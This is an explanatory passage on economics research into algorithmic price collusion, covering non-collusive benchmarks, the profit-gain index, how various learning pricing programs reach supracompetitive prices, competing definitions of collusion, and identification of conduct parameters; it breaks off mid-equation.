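# Estimating what uncoordinated AI agents would have done: the non-collusive benchmark in collusion detection

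## What is a non-collusive benchmark, and why does detecting collusion need one?

Collusion is coordination among sellers who would otherwise compete, usually to keep prices above the competitive level. When people set the prices, the evidence was typically a meeting, a telephone call or a letter. Today many firms leave pricing to software. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a report that by 2018 the average product on Amazon changed price every ten minutes, too often for a person to approve each change. Some pricing programs learn by trying prices, recording the profit and adjusting. Researchers call these learning programs agents, and have asked whether several of them, each told only to maximize its profit, might end up charging what a cartel would charge.

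A finding that agents coordinated nearly always rests on showing that the observed prices are higher than those the same agents, with the same costs and customers, would have charged without coordinating. Those uncoordinated prices are called the non-collusive benchmark, or baseline, and the term also covers the behaviour and profits that go with them. If the agents did coordinate, the uncoordinated market never existed, so the benchmark has to be calculated or estimated. Prices above whatever competitive benchmark is in use are called supracompetitive, whether the cause is coordination, bad learning or a badly chosen benchmark.

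Collusion can be explicit or tacit. In explicit collusion, firms communicate and agree on a price or on how much to sell. In tacit collusion, there is no agreement, and each firm decides on its own to keep its price high because it expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting theirs.

Economists count tacit collusion as collusion because buyers pay the same high price whether or not the sellers communicated. Competition law mostly prohibits agreements. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) gives the practical reason that outsiders normally cannot see a firm's strategy, so enforcers punish the intent to collude, which they infer from communication. Tacit collusion without communication is therefore legal in most jurisdictions.

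### The standard simulated market

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, and the markup is the price minus marginal cost. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no participant can gain by changing only its own action. When sellers consider only the current period, their equilibrium price is called the one-shot Nash price. Most research on algorithmic collusion uses this price as the competitive benchmark.

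Competition drives the markup to zero in the simplest model, where rival firms have equal costs and sell identical goods. When customers have some preference between the products, each seller has a little market power, and the equilibrium price is above marginal cost even without coordination. A positive markup is therefore weak evidence of collusion, so we need to know how large a markup competition would allow.

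Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built a small market in which that question has an exact answer. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, call this type of market the field's standard benchmark environment. Two sellers offer competing versions of a product. In each period they set their prices simultaneously, and each customer buys from one of them or buys nothing, an option economists call the outside good. Both versions have quality 2 and marginal cost 1, and the outside good has quality 0. Differentiation, which measures how much customers care which version they get, is set to 0.25. As it approaches zero, all customers go to the cheaper seller.

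The split of customers follows a formula known as logit demand. Each seller has a weight that falls as its price rises:

A₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25), and likewise A₂ for the second seller.

Seller 1's share of customers is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

q₁ = A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1).

The 1 in the denominator is the weight of the outside good. With the number of customers set to one, seller 1's profit per period is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

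The one-shot Nash price follows from weighing a small price rise. A seller with share q that raises its price slightly gains the increase on each of its q sales. It also loses customers, at a rate of q(1 − q)/0.25 per unit of price, and each lost customer costs it the markup. At the best price the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

p − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − q).

Both sellers face the same condition and q depends on the prices, so the equation needs a numerical solution, which is a price of about 1.473. At that price each seller serves 47.1 percent of customers, and 0.25 divided by 0.529 is 0.473, as the equation requires.

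A single owner of both products would do a similar sum. It raises the two prices together, so no customer has a reason to switch between versions, and it loses only those who stop buying altogether. The condition changes to

p − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − 2q),

and the solution is 1.925. This is the joint-profit price, the one a perfectly disciplined cartel would choose.

| | One-shot Nash price | Joint-profit price |
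|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.473 | 1.925 |
| Markup | 0.473 | 0.925 |
| Customers served by each seller | 47.1% | 36.5% |
| Customers who buy nothing | 5.7% | 27.0% |
| Profit of each seller per period | 0.2229 | 0.3375 |

The outside good matters here because it limits the joint-profit price. Without it, customers would have to buy from one of the two sellers. The one-shot Nash price would hardly move, to 1.50, but the joint-profit price would have no upper limit.

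Both sellers earn 51 percent more at the joint-profit price of 1.925, but neither can safely hold it in a single period because each can earn even more by undercutting the other. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) calculates that a seller that drops to 1.473 while its rival stays at 1.925 earns 0.368 in that period and leaves the rival with 0.118. A smaller cut, to about 1.66, earns the seller roughly 0.41.

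Repetition changes this because the rival can retaliate in later periods. The folk theorem in game theory implies that sufficiently patient sellers can sustain a wide range of prices, including high ones, as Nash equilibria of the repeated game. Showing that sellers were playing a Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't rule out tacit collusion. The price of 1.473 is a competitive benchmark because researchers, by convention, restrict the game to one period.

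### The profit-gain index and what it measures

To place an outcome between the two reference points, Calvano and colleagues used a simple ratio, here called the profit-gain index:

index = (observed profit − one-shot Nash profit) / (joint-profit maximum − one-shot Nash profit).

The fraction is 0 when sellers earn the benchmark profit and 1 when they fully maximise their joint profit. In this market the denominator is 0.3375 − 0.2229 = 0.1146, so sellers who each earn 0.30 score about 0.67. The benchmark profit appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

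The sellers in the 2020 experiments were Q-learning programs. A Q-learner keeps a running score for each action in each situation. Here the actions were 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the one-shot Nash price to just above the joint-profit price, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. After each period, the program moves the score of the price it just used part of the way towards the profit it earned plus 95 percent of the best score available in the next situation. It usually picks the price with the highest score, but sometimes picks at random, less and less often as the run goes on. It has no information about demand and cannot send messages.

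Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation. The average index ranged from 70 to 90 percent across these combinations. In one representative setting, it was 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Learning was slow, and behaviour took from about 400,000 to several million periods to settle.

They also checked whether their learners would price competitively when coordination could not be profitable. The index fell as the learners gave less weight to future profits, reaching 16 percent when a unit of profit next period counted for only 0.35 of a unit today. The coarse price grid could account for most of what remained, because it did not include the one-shot Nash price, and two sellers charging the nearest price above it would have an index of about 12 percent. So 1.473 is a fair approximation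 of what these particular learners charge when they have little reason to fear retaliation, though the index rose again slightly when the weight on future profits fell further.

Those results are for a simple, slow kind of program. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had language models run four sellers in the same kind of market for 200 periods without communicating. He used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning at its lowest setting. When all four sellers ran the same model, the index was 79 percent for Claude, 72 percent for Gemini and 24 percent for DeepSeek. GPT markets captured none of the extra profit. The index needed new reference prices because, with four sellers, the one-shot Nash price falls to 1.33 and the joint-profit price rises to 2.05.

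The GPT sellers' profits fell because their prices drifted above the joint-profit price and many customers bought nothing, not because the sellers were competing hard. Since the index is based on profit, it is negative when prices are far too high as well as when they are too low. Lee therefore reported a second index based on prices.

The index also overstates how far prices have moved from the one-shot Nash price toward the joint-profit price. Profit rises steeply at the start of that range and flattens out near the end. If both sellers charged 1.70, halfway between the two reference prices, the index would already be about 0.71. For two sellers at a common steady price, an index of 70 to 90 percent corresponds to prices of roughly 1.70 to 1.80. Those prices are 15 to 22 percent above the benchmark, which is a lot for customers to pay, but "90 percent collusive" would be a poor description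 of them.

A high index does not establish coordination either. Based on den Boer and colleagues' figures for this market, two sellers who picked prices at random from the 15-price grid would earn 0.2799 each, an index of about 0.5, without learning anything. Two sellers who always charged 1.925, whatever the other did, would have an index of 1, although neither could deter the other from undercutting. Calvano and colleagues agree that high prices alone do not prove collusion, which by their definition requires a scheme of reward and punishment that makes high prices worth keeping. The two groups agree on the arithmetic of the benchmark but disagree about whether the Q-learners had such a scheme.

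### Two meanings of "deviation"

Work on detection uses the word "deviation" for two things. In a benchmark-deviation test, an investigator estimates how sellers would behave without coordinating and flags collusion if their actual behaviour differs from the estimate. In a forced-deviation test, the investigator makes one agent cut its price and checks whether the others punish it, as Calvano and colleagues did with their trained programs.

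Only the benchmark-deviation test needs an estimate of the competitive level. An investigator who forces one agent to cut its price can observe the price the agents had settled on and watch how they respond to the cut, without knowing whether the competitive price is 1.473 or 1.6. But this requires control over at least one agent, and firms do not usually disclose even the details of their pricing software. Finding that the other agents punish the cut also would not show how much customers had overpaid. An authority that has only market data, or that must put a figure on the harm, therefore still needs a benchmark.

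*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that regulators should not try to avoid the problem with a blanket ban on agents responding to one another, because in some markets agents need the information that passes between them through ordinary trading to find the competitive outcome. The argument relies on a worst-case construction that may be unlike most real markets, but it is still a reason to doubt that responsiveness alone distinguishes colluding agents from competing ones.

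### The numbers a real market does not supply

Everything so far depended on knowing that marginal cost is 1, quality is 2 and differentiation is 0.25. The experimenter chose those values, so computing the benchmark takes a few lines of algebra. In a deployed market, the values aren't given. Bichler and colleagues point out that empirical studies typically lack the knowledge of cost and demand that makes such comparisons possible in simulations.

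The same prices and sales can come from a cartel or from competition, depending on costs and demand. Suppose an authority sees two sellers, each charging 1.925 and serving 36.5 percent of customers. In the market described above, this is the outcome of a perfect cartel. If demand is the same but marginal cost is 1.53, the competitive markup is 0.25 / (1 − 0.365), or about 0.39, and the one-shot Nash price is 1.925. If marginal cost stays at 1 but customers care more about which version they buy, with differentiation at 0.59 and quality at 2.10, the one-shot Nash price is again 1.925, and each seller again serves 36.5 percent. The profit-gain index is 1 in the first market and 0 in the other two.

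An authority would have trouble ruling some of these out from company records, because accounts record total spending better than the cost of one more unit, and they don't record customers' attachment to a brand. Courthoud quotes the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke as saying that without a natural experiment or some other counterfactual, enforcers may not readily tell whether a price is too high, or why. Watching for longer doesn't help if costs and demand stay the same, because all three markets would show the same prices and sales every day.

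## What counts as uncoordinated behaviour for agents that learn?

Even an authority that knew every cost and the whole demand curve would have to decide what the agents would have done without coordinating. The usual benchmark is the one-shot Nash price. But learning programs start without information about the demand curve or their rivals' plans, and several kinds settle on prices above that benchmark even though nothing in their design lets them coordinate. Researchers disagree about whether to call that collusion.

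### The candidate benchmarks

Price-taking is the strictest candidate benchmark. Each seller treats the market price as beyond its control, and competition pushes that price down to marginal cost. The assumption suits wheat farmers better than sellers of distinguishable products. Even the one-shot Nash price of 1.473 in the standard simulated market would be supracompetitive under this benchmark.

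The one-shot Nash price assumes that each seller knows how its sales depend on everyone's prices, predicts its rivals' prices correctly and chooses the best reply for the current period. A program that learns by trial and error can do none of this at the start. Depending on the program, it may or may not end up pricing as if it could.

A third option keeps the repeated game but rules out threats, so the benchmark is any equilibrium in which no seller punishes a rival for cutting its price. This definition doesn't always lead back to the one-shot Nash price, although economists expected it to because they have generally assumed that threats sustain high prices.

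An investigator could also run independent learners that have no memory of their rivals' prices. Such programs can't tell when a rival has cut its price, so they can't retaliate, and any high prices they reach must have another cause. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov on programs with too little memory to make threats. Those programs reached supracompetitive prices when they had limited scope to experiment, but not when they could experiment fully.

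The remaining candidate benchmark is the prices people charged before the agents took over. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. A before-and-after comparison measures the effect of the software, which may differ from the effect of coordination. Software might raise margins by estimating demand better, although a station with no competitor should then have gained too. And if the people who set the earlier prices were already colluding tacitly, those prices are too high to serve as a competitive benchmark.

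### Learners that misread the market

Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, tried to build pricing programs that could not collude in any sense, and found that they reached cartel prices anyway. Their two sellers have no costs, and seller 1 sells

q₁ = 1 − p₁ + 0.7p₂,

with the same formula for seller 2. The one-shot Nash price is 0.77 and the joint-profit price is 1.67. The programs do not communicate. Each one maximises only the current period's profit, so the prospect of a later punishment cannot influence it. In every period a program goes through the same steps:

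1. It holds two descriptions of its rival. In one, the rival's price is a constant. In the other, the rival's price moves in a straight line with the program's own price.
2. It works out the best price under each description and charges a weighted average of the two, plus a small random shock.
3. Once it has seen both prices, it re-estimates the two descriptions by least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data.
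4. It moves weight towards the description with the higher average profit so far.

Suppose the straight-line description has all the weight. Call its estimated slope s, and suppose the estimates fit the prices that the sellers actually charge. The program's price is then

p = 1 / (1.3 − 0.7s),

which is 0.77 when s is 0 and 1.67 when s is 1.

The true slope is zero, because neither program sees the other's price before choosing its own, and most of the time the estimates stay near zero. Occasionally the random shocks move both prices in the same direction for a few periods, and both estimated slopes rise. The higher estimates imply that a rival will match a price rise, and so that a seller will lose fewer customers by raising its price. Both programs therefore raise their prices at about the same time. In the new data the two prices do rise together, so the estimated slopes climb quickly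 to nearly one. The rises stop near the joint-profit price. After that, only the independent shocks move prices, so the estimated slopes fall again. One seller then cuts its price, and the other waits a while before undercutting it. An outsider would see joint price rises followed by what looks like a price war.

Average profit in the simulations was 0.680 per period, compared with 0.591 when both programs used only the constant description. That is about 0.36 on the profit-gain index. Cho and Williams conclude that parallel price rises to cartel levels are not evidence of collusion unless the investigator also has inside information about the algorithm.

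The one-shot Nash price is the only stable resting point of the process. High-price episodes become exponentially rarer as the programs give less weight to each new observation, and they disappear as the number of sellers grows. So even for these programs, what they would have charged without coordinating depends on how fast they learn and how long one observes them.

Simpler pricing software ignores rivals' prices. It fits a demand curve to the seller's own past prices and sales, charges the price that maximises estimated profit, and repeats. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, studied sellers that start with random, independent prices and then follow this rule. In their two-seller example, each seller sells 1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's. The one-shot Nash price is 0.67, and the price that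 maximises joint profit is 1.

Suppose both sellers start by trying prices somewhat below 0.67. Their estimates are sound at first and lead both to raise their prices over the same periods. Each program now has data in which it raised its price and lost few customers, because its rival's price was rising too. The program has no record of the rival's price, so it underestimates how strongly customers respond to its own price and raises it again. This is omitted-variable bias. The sellers experimented independently, but their prices became correlated because both were learning at the same time.

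The long-run price has a simple form. Let r be the amount by which the rival's price has typically risen, in the accumulated data, for each unit rise in the seller's own. When both sellers' prices have settled at a common level, that level is

p = 1 / (1.5 − 0.5r).

Suppose instead that two sellers know the demand curve perfectly, and each maximises its own profit plus τ times the other's. The weight τ, called the internalisation parameter, is 0 for independent sellers and 1 for a cartel. Their price is 1 / (1.5 − 0.5τ), the same formula as before with τ in place of r. An investigator who knew demand exactly and inferred τ from the earlier sellers' settled price would therefore wrongly conclude that those sellers cared about each other's profits, when they had only left a variable out of a regression.

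Baek and colleagues ran 2,500 simulations in which both sellers' early prices averaged 0.66, just under the one-shot Nash price. Prices stayed near that level in roughly a quarter of the simulations and moved close to 1 in the rest. The team then simulated the rule in a model of the Boston rental market with 801 representative rentals, each treated as a separate firm. After 50 periods of random pricing and 450 of estimation, the median rent ended above the competitive benchmark for most of the starting levels they tried. The benchmark was the observed rents, because the team chose the landlords' costs to make those rents a one-shot Nash equilibrium. The exercise therefore shows that the mechanism works with realistic demand, but it can't show whether Boston's actual rents were competitive.

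Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, doubt that such prices would last. In their simulations, sellers that ignore rivals and experiment at the same declining rate often settle well above the one-shot Nash price. When one seller experiments much more than the other, long-run prices cluster near the one-shot Nash price and near-cartel outcomes disappear. Prices also converge to the competitive level if the sellers never stop experimenting, because the independent variation in their prices outweighs the correlation. A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its demand estimate earns more than one that doesn't, so firms have a reason to include them. High prices of this kind therefore require firms to experiment at similar rates, stop early and keep using an inferior model. Some firms may keep using that model because collecting rivals' prices can be costly or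 impossible.

### Learners that stop experimenting too soon

Q-learners can also make the cruder mistake of never learning that undercutting is profitable. Chica and colleagues prove that this can happen to programs whose scores all start at zero. Each program picks prices at random until a deadline, with higher-scoring prices more likely to be picked, and then always charges the price with the highest score.

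Suppose every program happens to draw the same high price in every period before the deadline. The score of that price grows, but the scores of the other prices stay at zero because a program revises a price's score only when it charges that price. After the deadline, every program therefore charges the high price forever, even though a price cut would be profitable.

With two sellers and 15 prices, the proof's minimum probability of lock-in at a high price is at most 1 in 50,625. This minimum counts only one of the many routes to a high price, so the true frequency could be much greater, but the theorem establishes only that lock-in is possible. The same argument applies to the competitive price. Identical programs in identical markets can therefore lock in at the one-shot Nash price or well above it, depending on early luck, so a benchmark built from such learners would be a range of prices.

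Chica and colleagues also show that some score tables contain a real punishment. If any seller cut its price, all sellers would switch to the competitive price and stay there. The punishment never occurs as long as nobody cuts, so market data would look the same as for programs that would keep charging the high price whatever their rivals did. In later work, Calvano and colleagues call high prices backed by such a punishment genuine collusion, and call high prices "spurious" when they persist because the algorithms failed to find a profitable price cut.

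Learning errors can also produce cycles. Banchio and Mantegazza studied programs that learn to choose between a high and a low price, work discussed by Baek and colleagues and by Chica and colleagues. Each program updates only the score of the price it has just used. While both charge the low price, its score falls towards the modest profit it earns. Once that score drops below the high price's score, both programs switch at about the same time. The high price then earns more because both are charging it. Eventually one program tries the low price again and gains at the other's expense, and both return to the low price. The two programs' errors move together because each learns from the other's behaviour, which Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. This effect depends on infrequent experimentation and can disappear at other learning rates.

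Many learning algorithms do reach the competitive price. Baek and colleagues cite a proof by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner that a family of standard learning algorithms converges to Nash equilibrium in repeated price competition. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose programs priced competitively once they also updated the scores of prices they had not charged, using the profit those prices would have earned. A benchmark based on what independent learners would charge is therefore usable only if it specifies which learners.

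Den Boer and colleagues apply this kind of doubt to the best-known evidence of algorithmic collusion, the Q-learning experiments of Calvano and colleagues. In the forced-deviation test, when one program was forced to cut its price for one period, the other then cut its price too, and both prices typically returned to their old level within five to seven periods. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness.

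The critics reply that strategies with no collusive logic can produce the same pattern. Once learning has stopped, this period's prices completely determine the next period's. A forced cut puts the programs at a pair of prices off their usual path, and they follow their score tables until they return to it. Some of the entries they use along the way may be left over from early, poorly informed trials. To find out whether the programs had learned collusive strategies, den Boer and colleagues simplified the market to two prices, which let them work out which pairs of strategies are collusive equilibria. The programs did not systematically learn those strategies, and a substantial share of the high prices came from other ones. The researchers also found that a simple alternative algorithm could outperform Q-learning, which makes it doubtful that a firm would choose Q-learning.

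This critique weakens the claim that Q-learners reliably learn to punish, but the Q-learners still charged high prices. If they reached those prices without coordinating, the one-shot Nash price is a less reliable prediction of what uncoordinated Q-learners do.

### High prices without threats or errors

All the programs discussed so far made some kind of mistake. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked whether high prices could arise when neither seller makes threats and both are doing well for themselves. In their simplest market, two sellers with no costs compete for one buyer, who always buys from the cheaper seller and pays at most 1. The one-shot Nash price is close to zero and the monopoly price is 1.

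One seller moves first and installs a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that, over many rounds, the seller earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. The other seller then chooses its own pricing policy with that algorithm in place. This policy may be as simple as drawing each price at random from a fixed distribution, which cannot contain a threat because it never responds to the rival's prices.

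Suppose the learner's rival sets a price that exceeds x with probability 0.37/x, for any x between 0.37 and 1, and equals 1 in 37 percent of rounds. If the learner charges just under x, it wins the sale with probability 0.37/x and earns 0.37 on average, whatever x is. It gains nothing by cutting its price, and a tiny adjustment to the rival's distribution makes a price close to 1 its best choice. A no-regret learner will come to charge that price, so it sells only when its rival charges 1 and earns about 0.37 per round. The rival wins all the other rounds and also earns about 0.37. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average in a market where the competitive price is nearly zero.

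The general theorems cover any no-regret learner and any second seller that earns at least what random pricing would have earned. They guarantee only a small share of the monopoly price, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give numerical evidence for a share of 0.74. If the learner satisfies a stricter version of no regret, the second seller can draw its prices from a fixed distribution that makes the pair of algorithms a Nash equilibrium, so neither firm would gain by changing its algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to expand to include such cases.

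A buyer who always buys makes high prices unusually attractive to sellers, though the theorems also cover a market in which the higher-priced seller keeps some of the demand. The second seller's behaviour matters more than the buyer's. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices converge to the competitive level when both sellers in the winner-takes-all market use common no-regret algorithms.

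Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepts the mathematics but rejects the word "collusion". He defines competitive prices as those of an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The second seller departs from that standard because it could earn more in any given round by charging just under the learner's price, but holds back to steer the learner. The learner, however, finds the best price for the demand it faces, as a good pricing algorithm should. Collusion takes at least two sellers, and a sensible definition must leave each of them some reasonable way not to collude. Hartline therefore calls the outcome non-competitive but not collusive.

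I see no gap in that argument if collusion means joint wrongdoing, but it doesn't help the buyer, and Hartline doesn't claim it does. He says regulators would need to act against such a seller as well, and may struggle to tell a firm manipulating the market from one that simply prices badly.

The word "equilibrium" in his definition also needs care. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, which Hartline wrote with two colleagues, proves that in some games a broad class of good learning algorithms stays a fixed distance away from every Nash equilibrium, however long the algorithms play. The paper treats this as evidence against using Nash equilibrium as the general standard of competition. Its alternative is a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' actions may be correlated but no player could gain by systematically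 replacing one of its actions with another. Because learners do reach the Nash price in many standard pricing games, the objection gives little reason to drop the one-shot Nash price there, though it is a reason not to take that price for granted in an unfamiliar market.

### Agents that differ, and agents that have just met

In most of these experiments the agents were identical and had trained together. Real sellers have different costs, buy different software and meet rivals that their programs have never seen. To study such conditions, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, trained Q-learners in 500 separate two-seller games. They sorted the resulting 1,000 programs by how much each had colluded with its training partner and how well it withstood a rival designed to exploit it. A firm in their study chooses a type of program and how fast that program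 keeps learning, then faces a rival from a different training run for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

Luo and colleagues looked for equilibria in these choices, where neither firm would prefer a different type of program. When the firms had equal costs, the profit-gain index was about 70 percent in one equilibrium and about 50 percent in another, where firms mix several types. Programs that had trained together could exceed 80 percent with little or no further learning. Prices were therefore high even without joint training, which raised them further.

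In Luo and colleagues' study, collusion depended on equal costs. When one seller's marginal cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, collusion did not last, because the lower-cost seller did best with a program that had learned to compete and adapted slowly. Calvano and colleagues had reported an index of 75.9 percent with an even larger cost gap, but they had given both sellers identical algorithms and settings. Luo and colleagues let each firm pick the program that suited it, which is closer to what firms do, although they assumed that each firm knows its rival's costs. Their result and Wu and Zeevi's simulations of unequal experimentation suggest that studies of identical agents overstate how often independent agents would reach high prices.

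Luo and colleagues also found no credible threats (punishments that serve the interest of the program carrying them out) among their trained pairs. If that holds more widely, a definition of collusion that requires such threats would exclude much of what the simulations have produced.

### What each definition would count as collusion

The definitions differ mainly in how they classify cases where prices are high and no agent is punishing another. The last column of the table shows which agents could have earned more by charging a different price if their rival's prices had stayed the same.

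| Case | Price above one-shot Nash? | Reward and punishment? | Who could have earned more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model averaging, during a high-price episode | Yes | No | Both sellers |
| Demand estimates that omit rivals, after both settle at a high price | Yes | No | Both sellers |
| Q-learners that never tried undercutting | Yes | No | Both sellers |
| No-regret learner facing a fixed price distribution | Yes | No | Only the seller with the fixed distribution |
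| Sellers that would punish a price cut | Yes | Yes | Both sellers, until the punishment began |

Under a definition based on price alone, every row counts as collusion. This definition tracks what customers pay, but it would also classify firms as colluding because they used poor software.

Calvano and colleagues, following the economist Joseph Harrington, count only the last row as collusion. They argue that high prices without punishment reflect a failure to optimise, which a firm would correct if it noticed. The gain from correcting it can be large. In Cho and Williams's market, a seller whose rival charges 1.67 earns 0.83 by matching that price and could earn 1.17 by charging 1.08. But a firm may not notice the failure. If one of those sellers went back to treating its rival's price as a constant, its average profit would fall from 0.68 to 0.59, because the high-price episodes would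 stop. A firm that judged its software by profit would therefore keep the faulty version. In the fourth row, neither firm gains by replacing its algorithm, so the high price is not an error that better software would remove.

Hartline's definition requires both sellers to depart from competitive behaviour, so the fourth row does not count as collusion. A seller fails the related test of calibrated regret if it could have earned more by systematically replacing each price it used with another. Both sellers would fail it in the other four rows, whether they were scheming or incompetent. Under US law as Chica and colleagues describe it, none of the five cases is unlawful without an agreement.

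The one-shot Nash price remains the natural benchmark for measuring what customers lost, because the loss is the same whatever caused it. To decide whether agents coordinated, it is better to compare their prices with what the same programs would have charged without any means of coordinating. For several of the programs described here, that price is already above the one-shot Nash price, so an investigator who used the one-shot Nash price for both purposes would blame coordination for the whole gap between it and the observed price.

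## Can prices and quantities alone reveal how firms compete?

In the standard simulated market, a perfect cartel and a pair of competitors with higher costs can both charge 1.925, but they respond differently when demand changes. If every customer became willing to pay 0.50 more for either product, the cartel would raise its price to 2.31, while the competitors would raise theirs only to 2.00. Since the early 1980s, economists have tried to use such differences to measure competition without cost data. The method works for some changes in demand but not others, and in 2026 economists were still correcting the list of which ones work.

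### One equation for all degrees of competition

The method is easiest to follow when the sellers offer identical goods at a single price P. Let Q be their total sales. Selling more lowers the price, so dP/dQ, the rate at which the price changes with total sales, is negative.

Suppose one owner controls all the sellers and considers selling one more unit. The unit brings in P, but the price falls slightly on all Q units, so revenue rises by only P + Q·(dP/dQ). This is marginal revenue, and the owner expands until it equals marginal cost, MC. A price-taking seller ignores the fall in price and expands until P equals MC. There are also cases in between. If N equal sellers each choose a quantity and take the others' quantities as given, each cares about the fall in price only on its own Q/N units. A single equation covers all of this:

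P + θ·Q·(dP/dQ) = MC.

The number θ is the conduct parameter. It is 0 for price-taking, 1/N for the quantity-setting sellers and 1 for joint profit maximisation.

The equation also has a reading in terms of markups. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. Then Q·(dP/dQ) equals −P/ε, and rearranging gives

θ = ε × (P − MC)/P.

So θ is the percentage markup multiplied by the elasticity. A markup of 10 percent gives a θ of 0.8 if the elasticity is 8, but only 0.2 if it is 2, because a cartel could charge a much higher markup when customers are less sensitive to price.

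A θ above zero can arise without coordination. In the standard simulated market, where the products differ, the one-shot Nash price of 1.473 corresponds to a θ of about 0.11, if θ is calculated using the elasticity that applies when both prices move together.

Measuring θ is hard because cost is usually unobserved. Suppose demand is P = 10 − Q and the data show Q = 4 and P = 6. Then dP/dQ is −1, and the equation becomes MC = 6 − 4θ. The data fit both price-taking with a marginal cost of 6 and joint profit maximisation with a marginal cost of 2. If marginal cost is the same for every unit, the price-taking price equals that cost, and customers overpay by 4θ per unit, which could be anything from 0 to 4. An authority therefore can't estimate the benchmark price first and judge conduct afterwards, because each value of θ implies a different cost and a different benchmark.

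### Shifting demand and rotating it

Now suppose incomes rise and customers will pay 2 more for any quantity. Demand becomes 12 − Q, and the market moves to Q = 5 and P = 7. A cartel with a flat marginal cost of 2 would choose this quantity and price, since its marginal revenue of 12 − 2Q equals 2 when Q is 5. Price-takers with a flat marginal cost of 6 would still charge 6, so they don't fit the data.

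But price-takers with a marginal cost of 2 + Q, which is 6 at four units and 7 at five, also fit the data. So does every value of θ in between, with a marginal cost of 2 + (1 − θ)Q. Further demand shifts of this kind would not help distinguish the cartel from the price-takers, because both sell (a − 2)/2 units for any demand curve a − Q.

An investigator who knew that marginal cost was flat would need no further evidence, which is why the two markets at the start of this section were so easy to tell apart. A reseller that buys every unit at the same wholesale price may have flat marginal cost. Without that knowledge, the investigator needs to observe some other change in the market. A tax on the sellers wouldn't help, because a tax of 1 per unit raises the price by 0.50 under both explanations. Dearing, Magnolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Firm Conduct*, trace the usefulness of such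 changes to differences in pass-through, the share of a cost increase that reaches buyers.

A change in the slope of demand is better at distinguishing price-takers from a cartel. Suppose demand rotates from P = 10 − Q to P = 14 − 2Q, so customers would still buy four units at a price of 6. Price-takers would keep selling four units at that price, but the cartel would sell fewer because selling one more unit now means cutting the price twice as far. Its marginal revenue is 14 − 4Q, which equals its marginal cost of 2 at Q = 3, so the price rises to 8.

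| Demand | Price-taking, marginal cost 2 + Q | Joint maximisation, marginal cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 − Q | Q = 4, P = 6 | Q = 4, P = 6 |
| 12 − Q | Q = 5, P = 7 | Q = 5, P = 7 |
| 14 − 2Q | Q = 4, P = 6 | Q = 3, P = 8 |

The intermediate cases predict Q = 12/(3 + θ), so the quantity sold after the rotation gives the value of θ.

Bresnahan (1982), in *The oligopoly solution concept is identified*, established this result for linear demand and cost. Shifts in demand trace out how the sellers' price rises with quantity, and the slope of that relation is the slope of marginal cost plus θ times the steepness of demand. If the steepness stays the same, the data reveal only this sum. If the steepness changes while the cost curve does not, the data reveal each part separately. Bresnahan's demand equation therefore includes one variable that shifts the curve, such as income, and another that changes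 its slope, for which he suggested the price of a substitute. He argued that the same logic applies to nonlinear curves.

If the curves need not be straight lines, the three rows of the table don't rule out price-taking. Price-takers would also end up at Q = 3 and P = 8 if their marginal cost were 8 at three units, 6 at four and 7 at five, which is odd but possible. Matsumura and Otani (2024), in a later revision of *Identifying Conduct Parameters with Separable Demand*, point to a comparison that can rule it out, using two demand curves that lead to the same quantity. Suppose demand became 18 − 2Q and the sellers again sold four units, now at a price of 10. The conduct equation gives MC = 6 − 4θ before the change and MC = 10 − 8θ after it. Both refer to the cost of the same fourth unit, so θ must be 1 and the cost must be 2. The sellers can't be price-takers, because that unit would then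 have to cost both 6 and 10.

### Which changes in demand are enough

In a companion paper to Bresnahan's, Lawrence Lau tried to determine which demand curves allow θ to be identified, meaning that only one value of θ would fit even unlimited data. As Matsumura and Otani state his theorem, identification fails if and only if the demand curve is separable, apart from one special form. A demand curve is separable if all the variables X that affect demand act through a single index r(X), so that P = f(Q, r(X)). On this account, a single demand variable could almost never be enough, since one variable is already a single index.

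The proof has a gap. To show that two values of θ can fit the same data, Lau derives a relation between the two marginal cost functions involved, and he treats one term in it as if it depended only on output and cost conditions. In fact it can depend on the demand variables as well. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Matsumura and Otani replace the theorem with a narrower one, in which identification fails exactly when demand has the form

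P = Q^α·r(X) + s(Q),

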